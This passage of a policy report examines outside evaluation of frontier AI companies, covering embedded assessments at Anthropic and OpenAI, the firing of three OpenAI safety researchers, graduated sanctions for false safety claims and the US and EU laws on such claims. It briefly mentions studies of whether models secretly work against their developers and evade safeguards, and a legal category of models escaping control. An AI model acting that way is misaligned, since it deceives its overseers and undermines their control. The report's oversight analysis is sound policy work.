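Keeping reviewers on site continuously avoids most of these difficulties. US regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and a permanent team at each of the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal powers, but evaluators at AI companies are there by invitation.

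Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover monitoring of the company's internal AI agents, restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. These are sensible priorities after the incidents of summer 2026, and evaluators cannot easily study them from outside. But a review confined to them would not test whether a model is below a threshold for biological weapons. Charnock and colleagues list dangerous capabilities only as a possible later use of these assessments.

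### Access, redactions and the right to publish

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees doing similar work. They also recommend that the company grant further requests by default, give a reason for any refusal, and promise not to sue evaluators for work within the agreed scope.

The company could redact sensitive information before publication, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. A count of redactions would be less useful, because removing one paragraph could undermine a conclusion more than removing 20 names.

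Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings altogether as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. The clause could persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also distort the public record. If ten reviews produced six favourable reports and four unfavourable ones, and companies blocked three of the unfavourable ones, readers would see six favourable reports out of seven. They would know that three were missing only if companies had to disclose every review. Charnock and colleagues recommend guaranteeing that developers cannot block publication, which rules out such a clause.

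Publishing a serious fault may not get it fixed. METR's public account of its March pilot describes no formal route for raising a concern if Anthropic had refused to act. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but another company might not. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report first to a named senior employee, who would be accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

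The final step, reporting to a government body, would help most when a company's leaders are the problem. It is also the step companies are least likely to accept voluntarily.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give an outside team ongoing access to the company, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day that his company would follow, and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the approach.

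Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could plausibly satisfy the accord by hiring an outside auditor without giving anyone the access that Amodei and Altman had promised.

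Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on October 15 that it had started giving METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch, reports that METR can also describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in the summer.

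Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator, with different access and publication rights. METR was the only organisation at the highest level when the programme began. Evaluators at the middle level receive less access but may still publish without approval. SecureBio, at the lowest level, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. A biology specialist like SecureBio would probably do any outside check of the claim that Claude Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities, so Anthropic could keep an unfavourable result private even though this is one of its most important safety claims.

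OpenAI's programme followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect this.
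- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.
- **METR** will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training.

Access varies with the task and can include checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff. None of the four tasks concerns chemical or biological weapons.

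Critics argue that this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

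Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme does not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had promised in September. The critics are right on the published terms, because an employee doing risk assessment could normally read internal messages and speak to colleagues without asking permission.

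By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had an embedded team in place and OpenAI had signed its first agreements. Both had announced access and plans but no findings. If METR follows the quarterly schedule that Charnock and colleagues recommend, its first report from inside Anthropic will appear by mid-January 2027.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to explain how systems work and to point out problems missing from the documents. A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain those employees' position can be.

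Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Its report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cites people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

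The researchers dispute the company's explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really dismissed for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports all three statements and a letter that the researchers sent to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

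OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns and said it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors.

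The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the further breach, and outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers have left something out. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to evaluators could still share something the company's rules prohibit.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. The November agreement, which gives METR two assessments, is evidence against that. But the terms for contact with staff are restrictive. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a set process to obtain company statements about things they have learned informally.

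An employee is unlikely to raise a complaint about management if management has to know about the conversation first. Anthropic instead encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News.

Encouraging employees to speak to evaluators is safer for them if they know what they must not discuss. A company could give its staff a short written list of those topics and promise not to punish anyone for discussing the rest. It could still act against an employee who discussed a listed topic, and the employee would know which rule they had broken. Charnock and colleagues recommend protection from retaliation for evaluators who report serious concerns. Employees who speak to evaluators need it at least as much, because they have more to lose.

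### Who pays and who is available

Under the NeurIPS proposal, hosts would provide the facilities and pay panel members a fee, and the NeurIPS Foundation would cover the fees if no host could. Developers would not pay for reviews of their claims, which removes the most obvious financial pressure. But the arrangement depends on hosts having money to spare, and most of them would be public bodies or non-profits with other work to do.

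The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for embedded assessments. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, the independence requirements are that evaluators should keep editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. Anthropic similarly requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

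The operational part is hard to satisfy completely because an evaluator's reputation and future work may depend on access that only the developer can grant, even if no money changes hands. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks losing that access, and then could not check whether the developer has improved. A multi-year agreement would reduce this risk if the developer could not end it early over an unfavourable finding.

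The shortage of evaluators makes this dependence worse. A single evaluator, METR, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, carried out the first embedded assessment there, placed six people in the company, taken part in two reviews at OpenAI and agreed to do two more. Vishwarupe and colleagues also name it as a possible host for NeurIPS reviews. If METR's methods have a blind spot, it could affect the public's picture of both companies.

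Recusal rules would shrink the pool further. In a small field, many of the people qualified to judge a bioweapons test may have written a paper with one of its authors in the past five years. Stricter rules make the panel more independent but possibly less expert. The proposal partly deals with this by letting industry researchers advise the panel without a vote, as long as the statement records their advice.

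Demand for evaluators is likely to grow faster than supply. Companies need them for the White House accord, and Illinois will require annual audits of large developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from pre-release testing.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with finding and supervising outside reviewers. As introduced, Senate Bill 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in injury lawsuits. Assembly Bill 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help companies and regulators find auditors and learn of complaints about them, but it would not train new ones. The certification scheme might attract more people to the work by creating a market for it. But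 developers seeking legal protection would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the quality of certification would depend on how closely the state supervised certifiers.

### Leaks and capture

Developers worry that evaluators will carry valuable information to a competitor. Embedded evaluators may overhear conversations or see documents unrelated to their work, so the company cannot fully control what they learn. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the company limit and log evaluators' access, give them company devices, check any material they want to take away, and keep them away from unrelated projects. Evaluators would also wait for a set period before joining a competitor.

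METR and Redwood accepted similar controls during their monitoring review at OpenAI. The Straits Times reports that someone accompanied them on site and that the devices they used never left the building.

Courts can also order the disclosure of confidential information. In a case against Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company might fear that a frank report about its safeguards would later be used as evidence against it, and so prefer that evaluators write less down. The agreement can require evaluators to tell the company about any legal demand for information, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential, though the court may refuse.

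Controlled review also risks capture, in which reviewers become too sympathetic to the company they are meant to check. This can happen without any payment, because reviewers who share an office with the company's staff for months may come to accept its assumptions or want to work there. A waiting period before reviewers can join a company they assessed would reduce the second problem. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

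Precautions against leaks can make it easier for a company to capture its evaluators. If evaluators write their notes on company laptops and need permission to take them away, the company can see what they are investigating and could delay or narrow their work. Charnock and colleagues accept that too much control over notes or records would undermine a review. A neutral third party could hold the notes so that neither side can remove or alter them.

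The NeurIPS proposal relies on fixed terms, recusals, access logs and published reasons for each tier decision. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work inside the company periodically review an embedded team's findings. They also suggest rotating evaluators between assessments, although each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems, and the organisation would need enough qualified replacements.

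## How sanctions could rise with the seriousness of a breach

A reviewer who finds that a safety claim lacks support can say so in public, but the developer may lose little by ignoring the finding. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore include penalties in their proposal for NeurIPS. The right penalty depends on the breach, since forgetting to mention that a test took place offline is much less serious than hiding a bad result.

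### Five kinds of breach

The examples below use Frontier-7B, the fictional model from the sample submission, and assume a threshold of 24 dangerous answers.

| Breach | Example | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scope | The authors report a refusal rate but not which version they tested | The paper itself |
| Unjustified tier | The authors call a harmless scoring guide dangerous and keep it confidential | The guide, and a reviewer who can judge whether it would help an attacker |
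| Claim stronger than its evidence | The title credits refusal training with bringing the model below the threshold, but the threshold test did not include a version without that training | A comparison of the claim with the test records |
| Claim left standing after it lapsed | The developer replaces the tested version with a more capable one and goes on citing the old result | Version records, the date of the change, and signs that the developer knew or should have known that it mattered |
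| Knowing falsehood | Staff count 40 dangerous answers, and the paper reports that the model stayed below the threshold | The original results, and dated messages or testimony showing that those responsible knew of them before publication |

Anyone can spot a missing scope statement by reading the paper. Proving that the authors knew a claim was false usually takes internal records or a witness, and a conference panel would see only what the authors sent it. An evaluator working inside the company would have a better chance of finding that evidence.

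A claim can also be false without any breach. When a developer properly tests a model and honestly reports a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, the true rate may exceed that bound in up to one test in 20. Inventing a result is a breach even if the result happens to be correct.

A false claim always needs correcting, because people may be relying on it, but punishment should depend on what its authors knew and how careful they were. A deliberate exaggeration about toxic language deserves a heavier penalty than an honest mistake about biological weapons, even though the mistake could do more harm and so calls for a faster and more prominent correction.

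### The ladder proposed for NeurIPS

The sanctions would begin in the third year of the scheme. The senior programme committee would apply them after a recommendation from the confidential panel:

- **The authors give an inadequate reason for their choice of tier.** They receive a request for revision, with specific guidance.
- **The authors refuse to move a claim to a more open tier.** The committee describes the claim as weaker in its summary of the reviews, and the published paper carries the "Restricted Claim" label.
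- **The authors asked for controlled review without a good-faith reason.** The conference rejects the paper outright and refers the case to the senior programme committee. The worst cases go to the conference's code-of-conduct process.

It is unclear what a referral to the senior programme committee would add, since that committee would already be applying the sanctions.

Appeals would go through NeurIPS's existing process. The extra panel meeting on the choice of tier would be quick, which matters on a conference timetable, but it would not cover disputes about whether the evidence supports the claim. The panel that recommended the penalty would also hear the rebuttal, but an author accused of bad faith should be able to put their case to someone who has not already judged it.

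All three steps punish unjustified secrecy or a refusal to correct it. None directly punishes false claims, so authors who published all the materials behind a false claim would not face any of them. Reviewers could still ask those authors to narrow the claim, or recommend rejecting the paper. Knowingly making a false claim would presumably fall under the conference's general misconduct rules, but Vishwarupe and colleagues do not include it in the three steps.

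This emphasis makes sense because it is much easier for a conference to judge whether authors let reviewers see their evidence than whether a model is dangerous. Open evidence also gives others a chance to find errors.

The more serious gap is that the ladder has no step for a claim found to be false after publication. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention a separate proposal for a conference track for refutations and critiques, and argue that their own rules would mean fewer claims need correcting later. That is plausible, but some errors will still be found only after publication, for example when someone finds a better way to bring out a model's abilities.

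The penalties are also lighter than some the conference already uses. Under the proposed ladder, authors who abused the controlled tier might lose only one paper. According to NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook 2026* (2026), the conference removes authors and reviewers who collude from the reviewing system and rejects all their papers under consideration. It may also tell their home institutions, share their identities with sister conferences and impose sanctions at future meetings.

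NeurIPS could apply similar penalties to fabricated safety results, but some would need adapting. For example, reporting an author to their home institution achieves little if that institution is the developer that approved the claim.

### Correction after publication

Suppose NeurIPS accepts the Frontier-7B paper after a confidential panel finds its threshold claim adequately supported. A year later, another reviewer rereads all 2,400 answers and finds 31 dangerous ones, which puts the model above the threshold of 24. The proposal does not require anyone to tell readers about the new count, and the paper could keep its "Confidentially Reviewed" label.

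ACM's (2018) policy for its academic publications requires that every change to a published work be clearly communicated, along with the reason for it, and that readers can still see the original version. Applying the same rules to safety claims would let a regulator or customer check the exact wording of a claim at the time they relied on it.

NeurIPS could choose between three responses:

- **A correction**, if the main conclusion survives. An upper bound on the failure rate might rise from 0.1% to 0.17% and still be below the developer's threshold.
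- **A retraction**, if the main safety claim no longer has adequate support, as in the Frontier-7B example.
- **A notice that the claim has lapsed**, if the result was accurate for the version tested but the developer now sells a different one.

Each notice should give the date, the old claim, any new claim, and the reason for the change. If the reason depends on confidential evidence, the panel could still write that a second reading found more dangerous answers than the threshold allowed. The notice should also say whether the authors reported the error themselves, since a conference that is more lenient with authors who do so will probably hear about more errors. Polinsky's survey of the economics of law enforcement includes self-reporting among the extensions to the basic theory.

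A serious breach could also have consequences for authors at other venues. Under its academic integrity policy, NeurIPS can share information about submissions and reviews with sister organisations at any time, including after publication. Any confidential test material would need separate protection.

Retraction would remove the conference's endorsement, but it would not take the model off the market or change the developer's system card. To limit the damage, the conference could ask authors to notify any regulator or major customer to whom they had cited the claim.

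### Why penalties might start low

Vishwarupe and colleagues use the term "graduated sanctions" but do not cite the main theories behind it. Those theories come from research on shared resources, business regulation and the economics of crime, and they support graduated penalties for different reasons.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for long periods. She found that they often gave rule-breakers a first penalty too small to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (2008), she writes that this puzzled her, because she had learned from the economics of crime that penalties need to be heavy.

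She explains that the first penalty works mainly as information. Someone may have broken the rule by mistake or because of a serious difficulty. From a small penalty, they learn that others noticed and would probably notice again, but also that the community still trusts them. Everyone else sees that the rule still applies. If the breach passed unnoticed, people who cooperate only as long as others do might stop.

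Graduated sanctions are one of eight features that Ostrom associated with lasting institutions. She reports that about 73% of 33 later studies moderately or strongly supported the eight features taken together, which is weaker evidence for graduated sanctions alone. Members of the communities she studied also dealt with each other repeatedly and monitored one another. A mild first penalty therefore seems right for a missing scope statement, but a company that stands to gain millions by hiding a result could decide that the gain outweighs such a penalty.

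In Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation, government agencies start by trying to persuade companies to comply, then escalate through warnings, fines and prosecution to suspending or revoking a licence. Relying only on persuasion invites exploitation by companies that care only about profit, while relying mainly on punishment can destroy the goodwill of people who want to do the right thing.

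The theory also explains why relying on a single drastic penalty may work badly. If an agency's only penalty is closing a company, it will rarely dare to use it, and companies will know that. Smaller penalties are more credible, and the possibility of a severe one gives companies a reason to settle matters early.

Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* lists several publications as evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 study of corporate compliance with disclosure rules. He helped create the theory, so the list is not an independent assessment. Agencies have often found gradual escalation difficult in practice.

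Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that starting with persuasion fails when a profit-seeking company deals with the regulator only once. This is a concern for a conference because a developer can submit each paper under different authors. To identify repeat breaches, NeurIPS would need to record breaches by organisation as well as by author. The proposed ladder also has no step that depends on whether a breach is repeated.

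In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the economist George Stigler (1974) points out that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. The penalty has to rise with the offence to discourage people from choosing a larger offence over a smaller one. Stigler called this marginal deterrence.

Suppose exaggerating a result is worth $10 million to a developer and fabricating one is worth $30 million. If both carry a 20% chance of a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty for each is $20 million. On average, the developer would lose $10 million by exaggerating but gain $10 million by fabricating. Doubling the penalty for fabrication would remove that incentive.

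Minor breaches may not need a penalty. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, conclude from a formal model that some very minor harmful acts should be legal. A wrong version number, promptly corrected, would be a reasonable equivalent.

Applied to the five breaches, these ideas suggest a ladder like this one:

| Breach | First response | If the authors refuse to act or do it again |
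|---|---|---|
| Missing scope | Request for the missing details | Rejection |
| Unjustified tier | Request to publish the material or give a better reason | Weaker claim and a public label, then rejection |
| Claim stronger than its evidence | Narrower wording, or a correction if already published | Rejection or retraction |
| Claim left standing after it lapsed | Dated notice and a deadline for retesting | Withdrawal of the claim |
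| Knowing falsehood | Rejection or retraction, and a temporary ban on submissions | Longer ban, with notice to other conferences |

A knowing falsehood would bring a severe penalty, even on a first offence. The conference should require stronger proof for that penalty than for a request to revise, because a mistaken accusation would do much more damage.

### When a penalty deters

As a first approximation, Stigler says that an offender multiplies the penalty by the chance of receiving it. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100. A developer that cares only about money will stay honest if pF > G, where p is the chance of detection and punishment, F is the penalty and G is the gain from a false claim.

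In an invented example, a false claim would let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $10 million.

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $1 million | None is high enough, since even certain detection would cost only $1 million |
| $20 million | Over 50% |
| $50 million | Over 20% |
| $200 million | Over 5% |
| $600 million | Over about 1.7% |

A very large fine may not make up for minimal checking, even though this reasoning seems to favor it, because the authorities may be unwilling to impose the fine or may impose it on the wrong developer. If an honest developer faces a probability q of wrongful punishment, lying raises its risk only from q to p, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > G. With p at 5% and q at 4%, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion rather than $200 million. Stigler likewise notes that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence.

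Review can improve both probabilities. If nobody outside the company sees the evidence and p is 2%, a $50 million penalty has an expected cost of only $1 million. If reviewers can reread the original answers and this raises p to 30%, the expected cost is $15 million, which is enough to deter. Good records would also help an honest developer show it had done nothing wrong, which would lower q.

Reviewers should look hardest at the claims worth most to the developer, rather than choosing claims purely at random. Stigler shows that if each offence has a probability p of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A developer that makes ten false claims, each with a 5% chance of detection, therefore has about a 40% chance of getting caught at least once. This gives offenders a reason to commit a few large offences instead of many small ones, so a dishonest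 developer would probably lie only about the claims worth most to it.

Non-monetary penalties can make a small fine more effective, especially if they take away the gain. The basic condition assumes that a developer keeps its $10 million even after someone exposes the false claim. If it would lose that money, the condition becomes pF > (1 − p)G. A $1 million fine could then deter a false claim if the detection rate were above about 91%. If the developer also had to suspend sales at a cost of $40 million, the required rate would fall to about 20%.

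A conference can withhold or withdraw its endorsement, but this will matter little if most of the gain comes from releasing the model, because a conference cannot suspend sales. Its penalties may have more effect on individual researchers, who want to publish and keep the respect of their colleagues. Braithwaite and a colleague interviewed executives after publicity crises and found that they also cared deeply about their reputations, even though serious financial damage was uncommon. A public finding of dishonesty could therefore deter people more than the financial loss alone would.

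### Whether penalties would silence developers

The main objection to penalties, and a serious one, is that developers would respond by making fewer or vaguer claims. Wan and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from publishing risk results.

A fine that deters lies could also lead honest developers to make vaguer claims, which would deprive readers of useful information. Suppose a developer's precise, carefully tested claim has a 2% chance of being false. If every false claim brought a $600 million fine, making the claim would have an expected cost of $12 million. If precise wording would earn the developer only $2 million more than "we tested this model extensively", the developer would do better to use the vague sentence.

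Graduated penalties remove much of this problem, as long as developers trust the authorities to distinguish mistakes from lies. If an honest error led only to a correction costing $100,000, the expected cost of making the precise claim would fall to $2,000.

They would not solve it completely, because a dishonest developer could still avoid punishment by staying silent or making claims too vague to disprove. Sanctions therefore need to cover both.

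A regulator or large customer could require claims by asking every developer the same questions about each release, such as which dangers it tested for, on which version, and whether the model crossed the threshold. Developers would be allowed to answer "We did not test this", but that answer would be visible and could delay approval or lose a sale. This would give them a reason to do the test and report the result.

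Under right-scaling, authors could not justify a release with a vague word such as "robust" unless they specified what they had measured.

A conference can apply only part of this remedy, because developers could still omit a test or not submit a paper. Readers would have no record that a result was missing unless someone had asked the developers for it.

Requiring claims could also lead developers to avoid the tests most likely to reveal problems, if they must report every result but can choose which tests to run. The requirement should therefore specify a minimum set of tests as well as what to report. A developer that runs these tests but cannot reach a conclusion should be free to say so without penalty, although it might still have to add safeguards or delay the release.

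## What the law does about false safety statements

Several governments can now fine companies for false safety statements, which a conference cannot do. California has banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do the same from January 1, 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, Senate Bill 315. The European Union's AI Act instead punishes companies that give its regulator false information.

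| Law | False statements covered | State of mind | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | What raises the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | About catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or compliance with its framework | No intent required, but statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Severity |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Severity and repetition |
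| Illinois SB 315 | About catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Good-faith exception | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Repetition |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied when the regulator asks for it | Intent or negligence | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Gravity and duration |

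### California's Senate Bill 53

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

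The bans are not limited to system cards, so they could also cover a blog post or an interview. They are narrow in subject, though. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
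- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The law covers claims such as a statement that a model is below a threshold for novel biological weapons, but not a statement that training cut a model's toxic output by 80%. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information already available in a similar form elsewhere, so a developer could argue that a model that repeats a published method poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

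The word "misleading" extends the ban beyond falsehoods. A company might accurately report the result of a very small trial and still mislead its readers by citing it as evidence that its model gives novices no help. But the statute doesn't define "materially", so a court would have to decide how much an error must matter.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed its model was safe but had barely tested it would meet only the first condition. A company whose tests looked sound but whose staff knew the results were wrong would fail the good-faith condition. The law ought to protect honest mistakes, so the exemption should cover a developer that tested carefully and reported its uncertainty, even if the model later proved dangerous.

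Lawmakers added this exemption while amending the bill. They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The remaining maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to it. By the deterrence calculation in the previous section, it would not deter a false claim worth $10 million even if detection were certain. The limit applies to each violation, so the attorney general could seek more than one penalty, but the statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company repeated a false claim in a system card, a blog post and a risk report, a court might find one violation or three.

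The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. A company with $400 million in revenue could break the law by lying about its model and face no civil penalty under that clause.

### Evidence the California law preserves

Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may do this in a system card. They do not have to publish the prompts, transcripts or scoring rules that would let a reader check the results.

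Companies may also redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Unlike the NeurIPS proposal, the statute does not require a company to weaken a conclusion when it redacts the evidence for it.

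The duty to keep records covers only information that a company removed from a published document. It does not cover test transcripts that were never in the document, although an investigator would probably need them to show that a reported result was false.

SB 53 gives officials no new power to test a model or inspect a developer's test records. The attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers, the courts and people inside the company, so the law's protection of employees may matter as much as its fines.

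That protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

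Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list of people employees may report to. An employee who took a concern to an embedded evaluator instead of the attorney general might therefore have no protection under this part of the law. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that this is a practical problem, and adding approved evaluators to the list would fix it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature replaced most of the original RAISE Act before it took effect. The new text, in a bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's two bans, its good-faith exemption and its rules on redactions almost word for word. Like California's law, it limits penalties to large developers, which leaves the same gap for smaller ones. It has no section protecting employees who report violations.

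Like California, New York settled on lower penalties than its lawmakers first proposed. The earlier version allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and the amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, which would have removed the increase for repeat offenders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

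New York's increase for subsequent violations may be hard to apply because the act does not specify whether a violation is "subsequent" only after an earlier finding against the company. If investigators discovered five false statements at once and each counted separately, the maximum in California would be $5 million. In New York, it would also be $5 million if an earlier finding were required, but $13 million if the court treated the last four statements as subsequent violations.

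The law is clearer about false contact and ownership details, which matter much less than false safety claims. Large developers must file a statement with a state office giving their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. If they fail to correct false information in it, the office can fine them $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. There is no such daily fine for leaving a false safety claim on a website. A daily fine would suit claims that stop being true, because the total would grow until the developer corrected them.

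Illinois adopted several of California's requirements for safety frameworks in nearly identical wording. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

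A developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the developer sends the attorney general the redacted version. The attorney general would therefore have to take a further step to see the redacted parts.

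The audits should make false statements about compliance easier to detect, but they may be less useful for detecting false statements about the model itself. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test its framework required, even if those tests were too weak to support the company's claim that the model was below a threshold.

Members of the public cannot sue under the Illinois or New York law. California also lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties, but its law does not expressly bar private lawsuits, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. Under all three laws, a false safety statement therefore goes unpunished unless the state's attorney general brings a case.

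### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has no general ban on false public statements about a model's risks. Its rules on false statements mainly cover what a company tells the European Commission.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

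Article 101 sets out the fines. A company can receive one if it intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignores a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- refuses access for an evaluation
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

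The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets a fine. Unlike New York, the EU has no separate maximum for repeat offenders.

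Suppose a developer states in a system card that experts found no dangerous uplift, when some did. That statement alone would not be grounds for a fine. But if the Commission asked for the experts' ratings, the company would have to disclose the bad results or risk a much larger penalty. Requesting the evidence is a better way to check a claim than punishing a false one after harm has occurred, but it depends on the Commission asking. Signatories to the EU code of practice must already send the AI Office a model report, which would help the office decide what to ask.

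### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

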